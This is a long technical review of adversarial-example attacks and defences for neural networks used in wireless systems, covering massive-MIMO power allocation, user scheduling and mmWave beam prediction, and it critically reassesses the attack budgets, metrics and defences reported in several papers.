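With the smaller network as surrogate and MR precoding, the attack transferred fairly well. In 2021 its success rate on the larger network was 25% at ε = 0.2 and as high as 59% at ε = 0.4, where random displacement reached 22%. With M-MMSE precoding, transferred BIM attacks were no more effective than random displacement, even though the M-MMSE network was easy to break with its own gradients. Both reached 9% at ε = 0.2, and at ε = 0.4 random displacement was slightly ahead, at 14% to 13%.

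In the 2022 experiments, the same M-MMSE transfer reached 20 to 30% at ε = 0.3 instead of 11%, and FGSM outperformed the iterative methods. When attacks were transferred from the larger network to the smaller, none exceeded 10% with either precoder, and the gradient attacks were only slightly more effective than random displacement. Manoj and colleagues caution against generalising from two networks and call for averages over several training runs, and the gap between their two M-MMSE results supports that caution.

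### One perturbation for every layout

A tailored attack also needs the users' true positions. According to Millán Santos and colleagues, passively listening to a cellular network reveals only a user's rough area, and provoking messages to a chosen phone narrows this to one cell. Locating the phone within that cell requires impersonating parts of the network, which they judge too complex for this attack to reasonably rely on.

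They therefore looked for a universal perturbation, in this case a single list of 40 offsets that the attacker adds to every layout. It might, for example, always place the third user slightly too far north. They computed it from 1,500 training layouts, using one of two methods.

The accumulative method starts with offsets of zero and goes through the layouts one at a time. If the current offsets already push a layout's total over the limit, it moves on. Otherwise it finds the smallest FGSM step that does so, adds the step to the offsets, and clips the result to ±ε.

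The other method computes the loss gradient for every layout, uses principal component analysis to find the main direction these gradients share, and moves each coordinate by ε along the sign of that direction. This works only if the gradients for different layouts have something in common. The method succeeded more often than the accumulative method and took about six minutes per cell instead of 48. Changing the number of layouts altered the success rate by only about 3%.

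On the smaller network, universal perturbations succeeded in up to 60% of cases when the attacker computed them on that network, and in up to 40% when the attacker used the larger network as a surrogate. Tailored BIM attacks succeeded more often than either, and random displacement succeeded much less often. But Millán Santos and colleagues tested budgets up to ε = 1, twice the limit that Manoj and colleagues had set for a practical attack, so the maximum rates don't show how often universal perturbations succeed within GPS error.

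### Centimetres or tens of metres

Manoj and colleagues treat ε as a distance in metres, so ε = 0.3 moves a user by 42 cm. In the channel model, this changes the user's average gain by at most about 0.2 dB, even at the minimum distance of 35 m from the base station. The correct allocation therefore hardly changes, and a network that exceeds its power limit after such a move would be extremely brittle.

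There is reason to doubt that ε is in metres. If it is, and GPS is typically off by a couple of metres, honest reports contain errors about ten times as large as ε = 0.2. Random displacement at ε = 0.2 already made 8 to 18% of the larger network's M-MMSE outputs infeasible, so the network would often fail on ordinary GPS positions even without an attack.

In *Defending Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-Based Power Allocation in Massive MIMO*, Sahay, Zhang and colleagues (2022) later used the same dataset with a different scale. They normalise the coordinates before feeding them to the network, so one unit equals the coordinates' standard deviation of about 145 m, and an ε of 0.05 moves a user by about 10 m. At ε = 0.1, or 20 m, FGSM made about 60% of one MR network's outputs infeasible. Manoj and colleagues reached 47% with BIM at ε = 0.1 on their larger MR network, and 46% at ε = 0.3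 on their smaller one.

Similar values of ε thus do similar damage in both sets of experiments, although the distances supposedly differ by a factor of 145. Neither paper by Manoj and colleagues mentions normalisation, and the simplest explanation is that their networks also took normalised inputs, though the comparison doesn't prove this because the networks are not all the same. If the inputs were normalised, ε = 0.3 moved each user's reported position by about 60 m in a cell 250 m wide. The outputs would still be wrong, because no arrangement of users justifies exceeding 500 mW, but the claim that the false positions fall within GPS error would no longer hold.

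Sahay and colleagues describe their displacements as tens of metres, but some are larger. In one test, BIM with ten steps of 0.05 each, about 103 m in total, made 99.27% of the larger network's M-MMSE outputs infeasible.

### What an infeasible output costs

An infeasible output does not necessarily make the system collapse, although Manoj and colleagues write that it does. A base station can detect the problem by adding the five allocated powers. It could then scale them down to fit its power limit, or return to its last valid allocation.

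It would need such a check even without an attacker. Sahay and colleagues did not select their test layouts for feasibility, and 4.6 to 9.2% of the clean ones produced totals above the limit, depending on the network and precoder.

The network in *Adversarial Attacks against Deep Learning Based Power Control in Wireless Communications* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2021) avoids infeasible outputs by ending with a softmax, a function that turns any set of numbers into positive shares adding up to 1. It multiplies these shares by the available power, so every allocation stays within the limit. The success rate used by Manoj and colleagues, which counts infeasible outputs, would be zero on this network, yet false inputs still reduced the lowest data rate among the users. Infeasibility is thus a poor measure of harm, since it counts errors that are easy to repair and misses allocations that respect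 the limit but serve users badly.

Defences against these attacks are also hard to judge. Sahay and colleagues placed a denoising autoencoder, trained to restore the original positions from perturbed ones, before the power-allocation network. Under the 103 m attack, it cut the share of infeasible outputs from 99.27% to 24.01%. But on clean layouts it raised the share from 9.15% to 20.64%, so most of the remaining failures came from the defence itself. With MR precoding, it instead lowered the share on clean layouts.

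The autoencoder passes the positions through a layer of 16 linear units, too few to preserve independent coordinates for 20 users, so some information about where the users are must be lost. A lower rate of infeasible outputs doesn't show whether the resulting allocation is good. The attacker in these tests also knew nothing about the autoencoder. Sahay and colleagues did not test an attacker with full knowledge, which they consider unrealistic.

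### Who could supply the false positions

The experiments let the attacker change all 40 coordinates, two for each of 20 users spread over four cells. Manoj and colleagues suggested in 2021 that the attacker could do this by spoofing satellite navigation signals near the users, but a spoofed signal reaches every receiver in range, and the attack needs a separately chosen offset for each user. With universal perturbations, the attacker doesn't need to know the users' positions but still has to change every report.

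The attack also computes a different set of false positions for each cell's network. If phones sent false reports to one central processor, all four networks would receive the same false positions, and a set computed to break the first cell's allocation might have little effect on the second's. The published rates apply to an attacker inside the processor, who can alter each network's input separately. As with other attacks on data inside a device, such an attacker could overwrite the powers directly.

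A single dishonest phone controls two of the 40 coordinates. If the network were linear with equal weights, the phone would have a twentieth of the full attack's effect on the total. Its true share is probably larger when it is in the cell under attack, but Manoj and colleagues did not test this.

Studies of other power-allocation networks consider weaker attackers. Kim and colleagues' network divides power between three users based on reported channel gains, and the attacker may be a dishonest phone or a transmitter that interferes with the pilots. With four subcarriers, changing all three users' gains did more damage than changing one user's, but with ten, an attack on one user was as effective as an attack on all three if that user was chosen to maximize the damage. In *Practical Adversarial Attacks Against AI-Driven Power Allocation in a Distributed MIMO Network*, Tuna (2023) considers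 malicious users and radio units in a system whose antennas are spread over many sites. Tuna found a substantial loss of performance even under the tightest constraints on the attacker, and rated the risk above that of conventional attacks.

Assumptions about what the attacker knows are also a weakness of other attacks. *FGGM* (2025), which attacks learned user scheduling, criticizes an earlier attack on user selection for assuming that the attacker could accurately learn other users' current channels just by listening.

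Someone who can falsify reports may not need gradients. Kim and colleagues tested an attack that simply scales down all the reported gains by the same factor. It did much less harm than the gradient attacks, which is evidence that the direction of the change matters. They also tried an attack that uses the data-rate formula to decide which gain to reduce first. This attack needs a surrogate's power outputs but ignores how they change with the input. With four subcarriers, it was nearly as effective as the attack that used the network's full gradient.

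Some of the harm from false gains would occur without a neural network. Kim and colleagues' base station also uses the reported gains to set each user's data rate, so a phone that understates its channel receives data more slowly even if the power allocation is perfect. The conventional optimiser works from channel measurements and doesn't use positions, so false positions become a threat only when the learned version replaces it.

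A phone could mount a crude attack by reporting a position far from its true one. If a phone 40 m from its base station reports that it is in the corner of the cell, 177 m away, the average gain implied by the channel model drops by 24 dB. The network would then allocate power for a user at the false position, and the resulting allocation could still be feasible. The phone would not need to know the network's weights or any other user's position. A base station could detect the false report by comparing it with its own rough estimate of the phone's location, a check that Manoj and colleagues mention as a reason to keep ε small. They compared their attack with random displacements of equal size, but not with a single phone reporting a position far from its true one.

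## What the attack does to the distribution of spectral efficiency

Allocations above the power limit are easy to count, but users notice their data rate. Manoj and colleagues therefore ran a second test in 2022, in which they converted the network's powers into spectral efficiency (SE), the data rate per unit of bandwidth.

### From SINR to a distribution

For each user, in bit/s/Hz,

SE = (τ_d / τ_c) · log₂(1 + SINR)

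The logarithm is Shannon's formula for the highest rate that error-correcting codes can achieve at a given SINR. The fraction in front accounts for overhead. Here τ_c is the number of samples in a coherence block, over which the channel stays roughly constant, and τ_d is how many of them carry downlink data. If 190 of 200 samples carry data and the SINR is 15, the SE is 0.95 × 4 = 3.8 bit/s/Hz.

Because spectral efficiency is logarithmic in SINR, the same proportional drop in SINR causes a smaller percentage loss for users with a strong signal. Halving an SINR of 15 lowers log₂(1 + SINR) by 23%, from 4 to 3.09, while halving an SINR of 1 lowers it by 42%, from 1 to 0.58.

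A user's SINR depends on where all the users are, and an average over many placements would hide the bad ones. Engineers therefore simulate hundreds of random placements, compute the SE for each, and plot the cumulative distribution function (CDF). The median is the value at which the curve reaches 50%. The low tail is usually measured by the value at which the curve reaches 5%, which 95% of cases exceed. Some papers plot several curves. *Deep Learning-based Power Control for Cell-Free Massive MIMO Networks* (2021) plots one for the rates of all users and another for the lowest rate in each placement. With no attacker, its neural network did worse than the optimiser on the lowest rate but much better than transmitting at full power.

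In an invented example, five placements have sum SEs (totals over all users) of 42, 47, 50, 53 and 58 bit/s/Hz. Under attack, the sorted values are 35, 43, 45, 50 and 57. The mean falls by 4, the median by 5 and the worst case by 7. The share of placements that reach 50 bit/s/Hz falls from three in five to two in five.

The two curves don't show what happened to any single placement. The one that had 58 may now have 57, or it may have dropped to 35 while the one with 42 rose to 57. The sum also doesn't show how the loss is divided among users. If 20 users share 50 bit/s/Hz and the sum falls by 5, each may have lost 0.25, or two users who had 2.5 each may have lost their whole connection.

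### A tenth of the median rate

Manoj and colleagues plotted the sum SE for the smaller network with MR precoding at ε = 0.5, the edge of the range they consider practical. They chose the false positions to lower the total power in each cell, rather than raise it as in the infeasibility tests. They treat lowering the total power as roughly equivalent to lowering the sum SE.

The sum SE reached 50 bit/s/Hz in 50% of cases without an attack, 20% under FGSM and 18% under BIM. The median fell by about 5 bit/s/Hz, or 10%. Over the system's 20 MHz bandwidth, this is a drop from 1,000 to 900 Mbit/s in total for 20 users in four cells, or from 50 to 45 Mbit/s for the average user.

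The 10% loss and the drop from 50% of cases to 20% describe the same shift, although the drop sounds much worse. The curve is steep around the median, so moving it 5 bit/s/Hz to the left takes many placements below 50 bit/s/Hz.

BIM did only slightly more damage than FGSM here, although it was stronger in all the white-box infeasibility tests on undefended networks. BIM's settings may partly explain this. Manoj and colleagues give a step size of 0.01 and 40 steps for BIM, which moves a coordinate by at most 0.4, while FGSM moves every coordinate by the full 0.5. If they kept these settings for the SE test, BIM could use at most four fifths of its budget.

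Total power is also a poor proxy for data rate. Suppose a user receives a signal of 100 units, interference of 9 and noise of 1, so the SINR is 10. If every base station halves all its powers, the signal drops to 50 and the interference to 4.5, but the SINR is still 9.1 and the user's rate falls by less than 4%. An attack that is better at lowering total power may therefore reduce the rates only slightly more. An attack that follows the gradient of the sum SE itself might reduce them further with the same ε, so 10% is not an upper limit.

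The infeasibility figures are much more striking, with BIM making 48% of outputs infeasible on the same network at the smaller budget of ε = 0.3. But even an output of 501 mW counts as infeasible because the limit is 500 mW, and scaling it back to the limit lowers each user's spectral efficiency by at most 0.003 bit/s/Hz. The two results also come from attacks with opposite aims, so neither can be used to predict the other.

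The SE test has no random-displacement control, although Manoj and colleagues included one in their infeasibility tests. It is therefore unclear how much of the loss comes from the attack's choice of positions and how much any wrong positions would cause. The missing control matters more if the network took normalised coordinates, as seems likely, because ε = 0.5 would then have moved each reported position by about 100 m in a cell 250 m wide. An error of that size could lower the rates under any allocation method that relied on the reported positions.

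### False data or a fragile network

Tuna compared an attack to random noise and also gave the same false data to the conventional solver. In the simulated system, 16 single-antenna radio units jointly serve four users in a 500 m square. The neural network takes the 64 average channel gains between units and users and returns 64 power coefficients. Its training examples come from a solver that maximizes the lowest user rate.

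The attack targets the sum SE directly because, as Tuna explains, a network could easily defeat an attack on total power by normalising the powers. The attacker knows only some of the 64 gains, so the method fills in the others from randomly chosen examples and runs BIM on each completed input. It then uses principal component analysis to derive a shift of +ε or −ε for each gain, as Millán Santos and colleagues did for each coordinate.

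With control of all 64 gains and ε = 8 dB, the attack shifted the CDF of per-user SE much further toward lower values than Gaussian noise did. The attack was only slightly weaker when computed on a surrogate network. But the conventional solver also did worse on the false gains, so part of the damage would occur without a neural network. An error of 8 dB changes a gain by a factor of more than six, and no method can allocate power well with such data. An attacker can also choose false data that would mislead a perfect solver, so the gap between the attack and the noise doesn't measure the network's fragility alone.

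Tuna also reports the median and the 5% point for attackers who control only some of the radio units or some of the phones. The attack did more harm than noise in every case, and the gap widened as the attacker controlled more units or phones. With half the radio units under the attacker's control, the system's energy efficiency, in bits delivered per unit of energy, fell by more than 8%.

Small random errors are much less harmful. *Learning-Based Downlink Power Allocation in Cell-Free Massive MIMO Systems* (2021) added random errors to the channel gains, with a standard deviation of 1 dB and a cutoff at 3 dB, to imitate the effect of trees and passing vehicles. The CDF of total SE did not change noticeably for one learned allocator and dropped slightly for another.

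According to Tuna, a base station could hardly detect a shift of 8 dB, because shadowing by obstacles causes deviations at least that large in about 32% of cases. This is true of a single gain, but if the attacker shifts all 64 gains up or down by 8 dB, their spread around the expected values grows from 8 dB to about 11 dB, and a check across all of them might reveal the attack.

### Re-scaling the powers

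The simplest repair multiplies all the powers in a cell by the same factor, so that they add up to the right total:

new power = predicted power × (correct total / predicted total)

If the network returns 200, 150, 100, 100 and 50 mW and the correct total is 500 mW, each power is multiplied by 5/6, and the first user gets 167 mW. Manoj and colleagues take the correct total from the optimiser's solution. A base station would not have that solution once a neural network had replaced the optimiser, but it could use the 500 mW limit instead. Sahay and colleagues treat the optimiser's total and the limit as equal.

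Re-scaling a cell's total power to the 500 mW limit eliminates infeasible outputs under any attack. If the base station re-scales every output, not just those above the limit, it also raises totals that are too low. In the SE test, re-scaling recovered only part of the loss under FGSM. Since it had restored each cell's total, the remaining loss must come from a bad split of power among the cell's five users.

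Re-scaling takes only a few multiplications, so it is worth using despite Manoj and colleagues' objection that it is specific to this problem and cannot protect, say, a signal classifier. A more serious weakness is that the test did not include an attacker who knew about the re-scaling. The attack lowered the total power, which re-scaling corrects. An informed attacker would instead look for positions that produce the worst split of power.

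A designer can also build the power limit into the model, as Kim and colleagues did with a softmax. In *Beam Hopping Low Earth Orbit Satellite Resource Allocation for Differentiated Services*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) draw a satellite's power shares from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces only positive shares that add up to 1. They report stable performance under bounded perturbations from FGSM, its iterative version and PGD.

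### Adversarial training

Adversarial training aims for a network that does well even on the worst input within the budget:

min over θ of [ max over ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε of *L*(θ, *x* + η, ρ) ]

The inner maximisation looks for the displacement η of the true positions *x* that does the most harm. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights θ so that the network still gives the correct powers ρ. Manoj and colleagues write the total power as the loss *L* for both, but minimising the total power would teach the network to allocate none at all. Their actual procedure is more sensible:

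1. Train a network in the ordinary way on true positions.
2. Use BIM on this network to compute false positions for every layout in the training set.
3. Train a second network on the false positions, with the optimiser's powers for the true positions as the correct answers.
4. Stop when the error on a separate set of false positions no longer falls, because adversarially trained networks overfit easily.

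This approximation of the formula takes little computation. The worst displacement changes whenever the weights change, so Mądry and colleagues recomputed it throughout training. Manoj and colleagues computed the displacements once, on the undefended network.

The retrained networks were properly tested with attacks that used the networks' own gradients, so the attacker knew the defence. The table shows the share of infeasible outputs, and its last column covers the basic iterative method (BIM) and the momentum method.

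| Network | Precoding | ε | BIM before | FGSM after | Iterative attacks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | MR | 0.3 | 48% | under 1.5% | under 1.5% |
| Smaller | M-MMSE | 0.2 | 58% | at most 13% | at most 13% |
| Larger | MR | 0.3 | 96% | 3.7% | 12–18% |
| Larger | M-MMSE | 0.2 | 91% | 8% | 20–25% |

Adversarial training clearly helped. Random displacement no longer caused any infeasible outputs, although the larger network with M-MMSE precoding still failed in at least a fifth of cases under attack. The iterative attacks remained stronger than FGSM on the larger network, so it shows no sign of the gradient masking that makes one-step attacks look better than iterative ones.

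The retrained networks may partly have learned to allocate less power. Every false position in their training data came from an attack that pushes the total power up, and the correct answer was always a feasible allocation. A network could reduce its errors by generally allocating less power, which would also make infeasible outputs rarer. Manoj and colleagues saw no loss of performance on clean inputs, but this doesn't rule out a general reduction in power if they judged performance by SE, because lowering all the powers together hardly changes the SINRs.

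With adversarial training and re-scaling together, the median sum SE was about 1 bit/s/Hz below its value without an attack. That is a loss of 2%, or 20 Mbit/s across the four cells, compared with 100 Mbit/s for the undefended network. But Manoj and colleagues tested this combination only against FGSM, and, as with re-scaling alone, the attack did not aim for a bad split among users. The infeasibility results for the same network suggest that BIM might not have done much more damage, though those results come from the attack that raises the total power.

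Tuna considers adversarial training unsuitable for power allocation. If even the conventional solver fails on the false gains, a network can learn to allocate power correctly for them only by allocating it less well for true gains. This seems to conflict with the unchanged clean performance that Manoj and colleagues report. But the two systems have different inputs, and the conflict would be weaker if the false positions were so close to the true ones that both needed nearly the same powers.

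In a newer paper on another component, *Adversarial Pilot Injection Against AI-Based CSI Feedback in FDD Massive MIMO Systems*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a more demanding test. They alternate between training the attacker and training the defended feedback network, then optimise the attack again for the finished receiver. The defence still reduced the channel error by 2.4 to 3.8 dB.

### Filtering the positions first

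Sahay and colleagues trained the denoising autoencoder in front of their power-allocation network on two versions of each layout, the true one and one perturbed with ten BIM steps of 0.03. For both versions, training minimised the squared error between the autoencoder's output and the true coordinates. The loss did not include the resulting powers or SE.

Sahay and colleagues judged the autoencoder by the share of infeasible outputs. Their results on clean inputs for the smaller of their two networks show the problem with this measure:

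| Precoding | Without autoencoder | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| M-MMSE | 5.31% | 14.57% |
| MR | 4.63% | 0.67% |

An autoencoder that reproduced the true positions perfectly would leave both rates unchanged. The fall to 0.67% with MR precoding means that the autoencoder altered the positions in a way that lowered the predicted totals, which is not necessarily an improvement. Re-scaling would have reduced all these rates to zero. Sahay and colleagues did not report SE, so we don't know whether the users' data rates got better or worse.

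They also compared the autoencoder with adversarial training, using larger displacements than Manoj and colleagues. With ten steps of 0.10 and MR precoding, nearly all outputs of the adversarially trained networks were infeasible, compared with about 10% with the autoencoder. But ten such steps move a user by about 206 m, often enough to put the reported position in another cell. When the attacker computed the perturbation on a surrogate, about 70% of the larger network's outputs were infeasible at the maximum budget without a defense. Adversarial training reduced this to about 58%, and the autoencoder reduced it to about 11%.

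Sahay and colleagues use the term "semi-white box" for an attacker who knows the power-allocation network but not the autoencoder used as a filter. None of their attackers knew about the autoencoder. This kind of test is still in use. *Causal AI-Driven Secure mmWave Beam Alignment with Defensive Variational Autoencoders* (2026), for example, trains a related filter for beam prediction on semi-white-box examples.

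All the autoencoder's layers are linear, so together they amount to a single matrix multiplication that compresses 40 coordinates into 16 numbers and expands them again. This removes displacements in at least 24 independent directions, which may explain much of the protection. An attacker who had the weights could easily calculate which displacements get through and put the whole budget into those. BIM would do this automatically if it computed its gradients through the autoencoder and the power-allocation network together.

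### The worst-served user

Sum SE can look acceptable while one user gets almost nothing, so Kim and colleagues attacked the lowest rate among the three users of their power-allocation network. Without an attack, the network's lowest rate was 94.45% of the conventional solver's with four subcarriers, 90.90% with ten and 83.73% with 20.

The budget limits the sum of all changes to a percentage of the total channel gain. The main attack computes the gradient of the lowest rate through a surrogate network and takes one step along it. The simpler attack is based on the data-rate formula and lowers the gains, starting with the one to which the rate is most sensitive.

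With four subcarriers and a budget of 10% of one user's gains, the simpler attack reduced the lowest rate from 94.45% to 87.77%. It reduced the rate almost as much when the attacker's estimates of the gains were off by up to 20% (to 87.84%) or when the changes themselves were off by up to 20% (to 88.67%).

This loss is modest compared with the effect of an ordinary design choice. When Kim and colleagues trained the network to match the solver's powers, it reached only 84 to 86% with no attacker present. It reached 94.45% when they trained it on the lowest rate. Their results are averages, so they don't show how often a user lost most of its rate. This can happen when a base station overestimates a channel and sends data faster than the user can decode, which reduces the user's rate to zero. Kim and colleagues did not test any defences.

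*FGGM* reports much heavier losses from an attack on a learned scheduler, which chooses the users who may transmit in each time slot. The attackers are phones that falsify their own channel measurements. They know the scheduler's neural network but not the other users' channels. They work out a plausible range for each unknown value from the mean and standard deviation of the training inputs, which the network contains. They then calculate an upper bound on how favourably the scheduler could rate any choice that includes a victim, and search for false measurements that minimise this bound. They use the same false values throughout the attack.

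When four of eight users were hostile, the worst-served victim's data rate fell from 88.5 to 26.6 MB/s, a loss of 70%. A version of PGD that tried random samples of the victims' channels reduced that rate to 52.3 MB/s. Random false measurements reduced the scheduler's performance to that of one that picks users at random. A single hostile phone in a group of 16 was much less effective, lowering the victims' rate by 9.5% more than random values did.

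With 16 users and eight attackers, the worst-served victim lost 46% of its spectral efficiency. Jain's fairness index, which is highest when all users have equal rates, also fell markedly. But the distribution of the proportional-fairness score, which the scheduler was trained to maximise, did not change, so an operator who monitored only that score would not have noticed the attack.

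## Beam prediction and reflecting surfaces

A base station has to aim its power as well as divide it among users. At millimetre-wave frequencies, between 30 and 300 GHz, a badly aimed signal may not reach the user. Walls weaken these waves severely, and a simple antenna collects energy from an area proportional to the square of the wavelength. Going from 3 GHz to 60 GHz makes the wavelength 20 times shorter, so such an antenna picks up 400 times less power. But short wavelengths also make antennas small enough to fit hundreds into one panel, and focusing their energy into a narrow beam makes up for much of the loss.

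### Choosing a beam from a few measurements

Narrow beams take time to find. According to *Causal AI-Driven Secure mmWave Beam Alignment with Defensive Variational Autoencoders*, 5G allows 5 ms for a sweep of 64 beams, so trying 128 takes about 10 ms. The base station has to repeat the search as the user moves, using time it could have spent sending data.

A neural network can shorten the search for the best beam because a pilot signal arrives by several paths, and the mixture depends on the user's location and surroundings. After training on many examples from one site, the network can infer the best beam from this mixture. In some systems, the phone sends pilots, the base stations receive them with nearly omnidirectional antenna patterns, and a central processor predicts the beams. In others, the base station sends pilots over a few beams in turn, and a classifier uses the received strengths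 to pick the best beam from a larger set.

### Four attacks on predicted beam vectors

Kuzlu and colleagues attacked networks that take the phone's pilot signals as input. The data come from DeepMIMO, a public generator of simulated channels. Ray-tracing software follows the radio paths through a model of a street or room, and DeepMIMO turns these paths into channels for the antennas and bandwidth the researcher chooses. Neighbouring positions therefore have related channels, as they would in a real place.

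The outdoor scenario is a street intersection at 60 GHz, with four base stations of 256 antennas each. The two indoor scenarios are a conference room at 60 GHz, with two access points of 32 antennas each, and a room at 2.5 GHz, with 64 antennas in the ceiling. The paper treats all three as millimetre-wave systems, although 2.5 GHz is below the millimetre-wave band.

The attacker knows the model and uses FGSM, BIM, PGD or the momentum method. Kuzlu and colleagues measured the attack's effect as the mean squared error (MSE) between the predicted beam vector and the correct one. Under BIM at ε = 0.9, the MSE reached about 0.5 outdoors and 0.2 in both rooms.

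These errors are weak evidence of fragility, because 0.9 is larger than the inputs. The example inputs printed in the paper are complex numbers with magnitudes of about 0.8. None of their real or imaginary parts exceeds 0.79, so an attacker who can change each part by 0.9 could set them all to zero. If every part moved by the full 0.9, the perturbation would have about 2.5 times the signal's power, a PSR of +4 dB. Interference that strong would also defeat a conventional receiver. Kuzlu and colleagues report no control with random noise, so it is unknown how much of the error comes from the computed direction.

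At ε = 0.10 the PSR is about −15 dB, and the errors are far smaller:

| Scenario | MSE under BIM | MSE under momentum method |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoor, 60 GHz | 0.01189 | 0.01209 |
| Conference room, 60 GHz | 0.00508 | 0.00525 |
| Room, 2.5 GHz | 0.00679 | 0.00674 |

The outdoor error under BIM grows about 42-fold as ε rises from 0.10 to 0.9. In a linear network, a perturbation nine times as large would multiply the squared error by 81, so these two points are not evidence of a sudden breakdown.

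Kuzlu and colleagues conclude that BIM is the most successful of the four attacks. At ε = 0.10, BIM leads only in the 2.5 GHz room, by less than 1%. The momentum method leads by 2% outdoors and 3% in the conference room. They base their ranking on curves that extend to ε = 0.9, where the attacker can erase the signal.

BIM and PGD give nearly identical results. In the conference room, their errors agree to six decimal places at all four budgets in the paper's table. PGD usually starts from a random point, so this agreement suggests that the paper's version started from the clean input, which would make it the same algorithm as BIM.

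The attack would be hard to carry out by radio. A phone that sent false pilots would mainly spoil its own beam, so the attacker would have to be a third party transmitting over someone else's pilots. In the outdoor scenario, that one transmission would reach four base stations through four different channels, whereas the simulated attacker sets every input value separately.

### From beam error to data rate

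The MSE of a beam vector doesn't measure how much data rate the user loses. For example, if the network outputs the antenna weights themselves, shifting all their phases by the same angle can produce a large error without changing the beam's direction.

If the network instead outputs a score for each candidate beam, the base station picks the beam with the highest score. Suppose there are 256 candidates and an attack raises the score of one useless beam from 0.1 to 1.0, above all the others. The base station then picks the useless beam, although the MSE is only 0.81/256, or about 0.003, the same as BIM caused outdoors at ε = 0.03. Adding 0.1 to every score instead would make the MSE about three times as large without changing which beam is picked.

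Two earlier papers from overlapping groups of researchers show how far apart the measures can be. Catak, Catak and Moldsvor (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Security Problems for 6G*, found that FGSM raised the MSE about 40-fold, from 0.00021 to 0.00843. *Security Concerns on Machine Learning Solutions for 6G Networks* (2021) repeats this figure but also reports the effective rate, which deducts the time spent on finding beams. It compares the network with an ideal system, which knows the best beam without searching, and with conventional beamforming, which has to search. Without an attack, the network came close to the ideal. The effective rates were:

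| Scenario | Conventional | Network, no attack | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.50 | Falls below conventional at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor, 60 GHz | 2.86 | 3.12 | 2.75 | 2.57 | ε = 0.06 |
| Conference room, 60 GHz | 9.41 | 9.80 | 8.69 | 8.61 | ε = 0.03 |
| Room, 2.5 GHz | 17.81 | 18.21 | 17.47 | 16.26 | ε = 0.05 |

The attacked system's rate never fell by more than 18%, although the paper calls it "inoperable". Small attack budgets were enough to remove the network's advantage over conventional beamforming, which was only 9% outdoors, 4% in the conference room and 2% in the 2.5 GHz room. A base station that detected the attack and switched back to conventional beamforming would therefore lose at most about 8% of its original rate.

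A better attack might do more damage. This one maximised the squared error rather than the loss in rate, and the paper's "modified FGSM" repeats full steps of size ε, which can overshoot. In the conference room, the rate of an adversarially trained network rose from 9.02 to 9.77 as ε grew from 0.07 to 0.5. An attack with a larger ε can always use the smaller perturbation, so the rise means that the attack missed more damaging perturbations within its limit.

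### Defensive distillation

The defence that Kuzlu and colleagues favour comes from image classification. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted a technique for transferring what one network has learned to another. It relies on the softmax at the end of a classifier, which turns raw scores *z*, known as logits, into probabilities:

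*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

*T* is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, at a high temperature such as *T* = 100.
2. Run the teacher on the training data and record its probabilities as soft labels. For an image of a 7, these might be 80% for "7" and 20% for "1".
3. Train a second network, the student, on the soft labels at the same temperature.
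4. Set the temperature back to 1 and put the student into service.

Soft labels contain information about which classes resemble each other, so the student should overfit less and respond more smoothly to small changes in its input. On one network, distillation cut the success rate of an attack from 95% to under 0.5%. It also doesn't require the defender to generate adversarial examples. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) reports that the inventors still saw this as the method's main attraction after others had broken it.

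The break exploited the large logits that training at a high temperature produces. To give confident answers at *T* = 100, the student must produce logits about 100 times larger than usual, and they stay that large when the temperature returns to 1. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

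With two classes, the slope of the softmax is *p*(1 − *p*). The slope is about 0.007 if the logits differ by 5 and roughly e⁻⁵⁰⁰ if they differ by 500, which rounds to exactly zero at the 32-bit precision common in neural networks. FGSM and BIM use only the sign of the gradient, so a small slope would not stop them, but a zero slope would because it has no sign. This effect, called gradient masking, also explains how *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) could find that distillation withstood FGSM.

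Carlini and Wagner got around the problem by dividing the logits by *T* before computing the gradient, which leaves the network itself unchanged. On handwritten digits, the existing attack had succeeded in 0.45% of cases, while their modified version succeeded in 96.4% and altered fewer than 5% of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded in 86% of cases on an ordinary network, so distillation had added no security. In a second paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), they introduced three attacks that succeeded on every image, with or without distillation, and showed that perturbations computed on an unprotected network also fooled the distilled one.

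Kuzlu and colleagues tested distillation on beam prediction six years later, without either of these checks. The MSE under BIM, multiplied by 1,000, was:

| Scenario | Defence | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor, 60 GHz | None | 3.16 | 5.23 | 11.89 |
| | Distillation | 2.03 | 2.86 | 5.57 |
| Conference room, 60 GHz | None | 2.28 | 3.17 | 5.08 |
| | Distillation | 2.49 | 2.99 | 3.84 |
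| Room, 2.5 GHz | None | 1.11 | 2.66 | 6.79 |
| | Distillation | 2.58 | 2.55 | 2.65 |

Distillation halved the error outdoors at the largest of these budgets. In the 2.5 GHz room, the distilled network's error at ε = 0.03 was more than twice that of the undefended network. The distilled network's error hardly changed as the budget grew, so most of it was probably there without any attack. In the conference room, FGSM did slightly more damage to the distilled network than to the undefended one even at ε = 0.10.

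The flat error in the 2.5 GHz room could mean that the network is robust there or that the attack no longer has a usable gradient. Kuzlu and colleagues write that distillation lowers the gradients to zero, which describes gradient masking. The case for masking is weaker outdoors, because the error still rises with the attack budget and BIM still does more damage than FGSM.

The paper also leaves unclear how the method applies to beam prediction. It treats the task as regression, and an ordinary regression network has no softmax whose temperature could be raised. The paper gives the softmax formula but doesn't explain where it is used. If the beam network has no softmax, any benefit must come from training on the teacher's predictions, and the explanation given for image classifiers may not apply. Testing the distilled network on perturbations computed on the undefended network would be a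 simple way to check whether it is really harder to mislead.

### Perturbed signal strengths

In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based mmWave Beam Prediction*, Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2021) attacked a classifier, with noise as a control. In their simulation, a base station has 24 beams, each about 15° wide, and serves a phone somewhere in a 50 m square. The phone measures the strength of 12 beams, and its classifier picks the best of all 24. The attacker uses the fast gradient method (FGM) to look for the shortest single step along the gradient that changes the classifier's choice.

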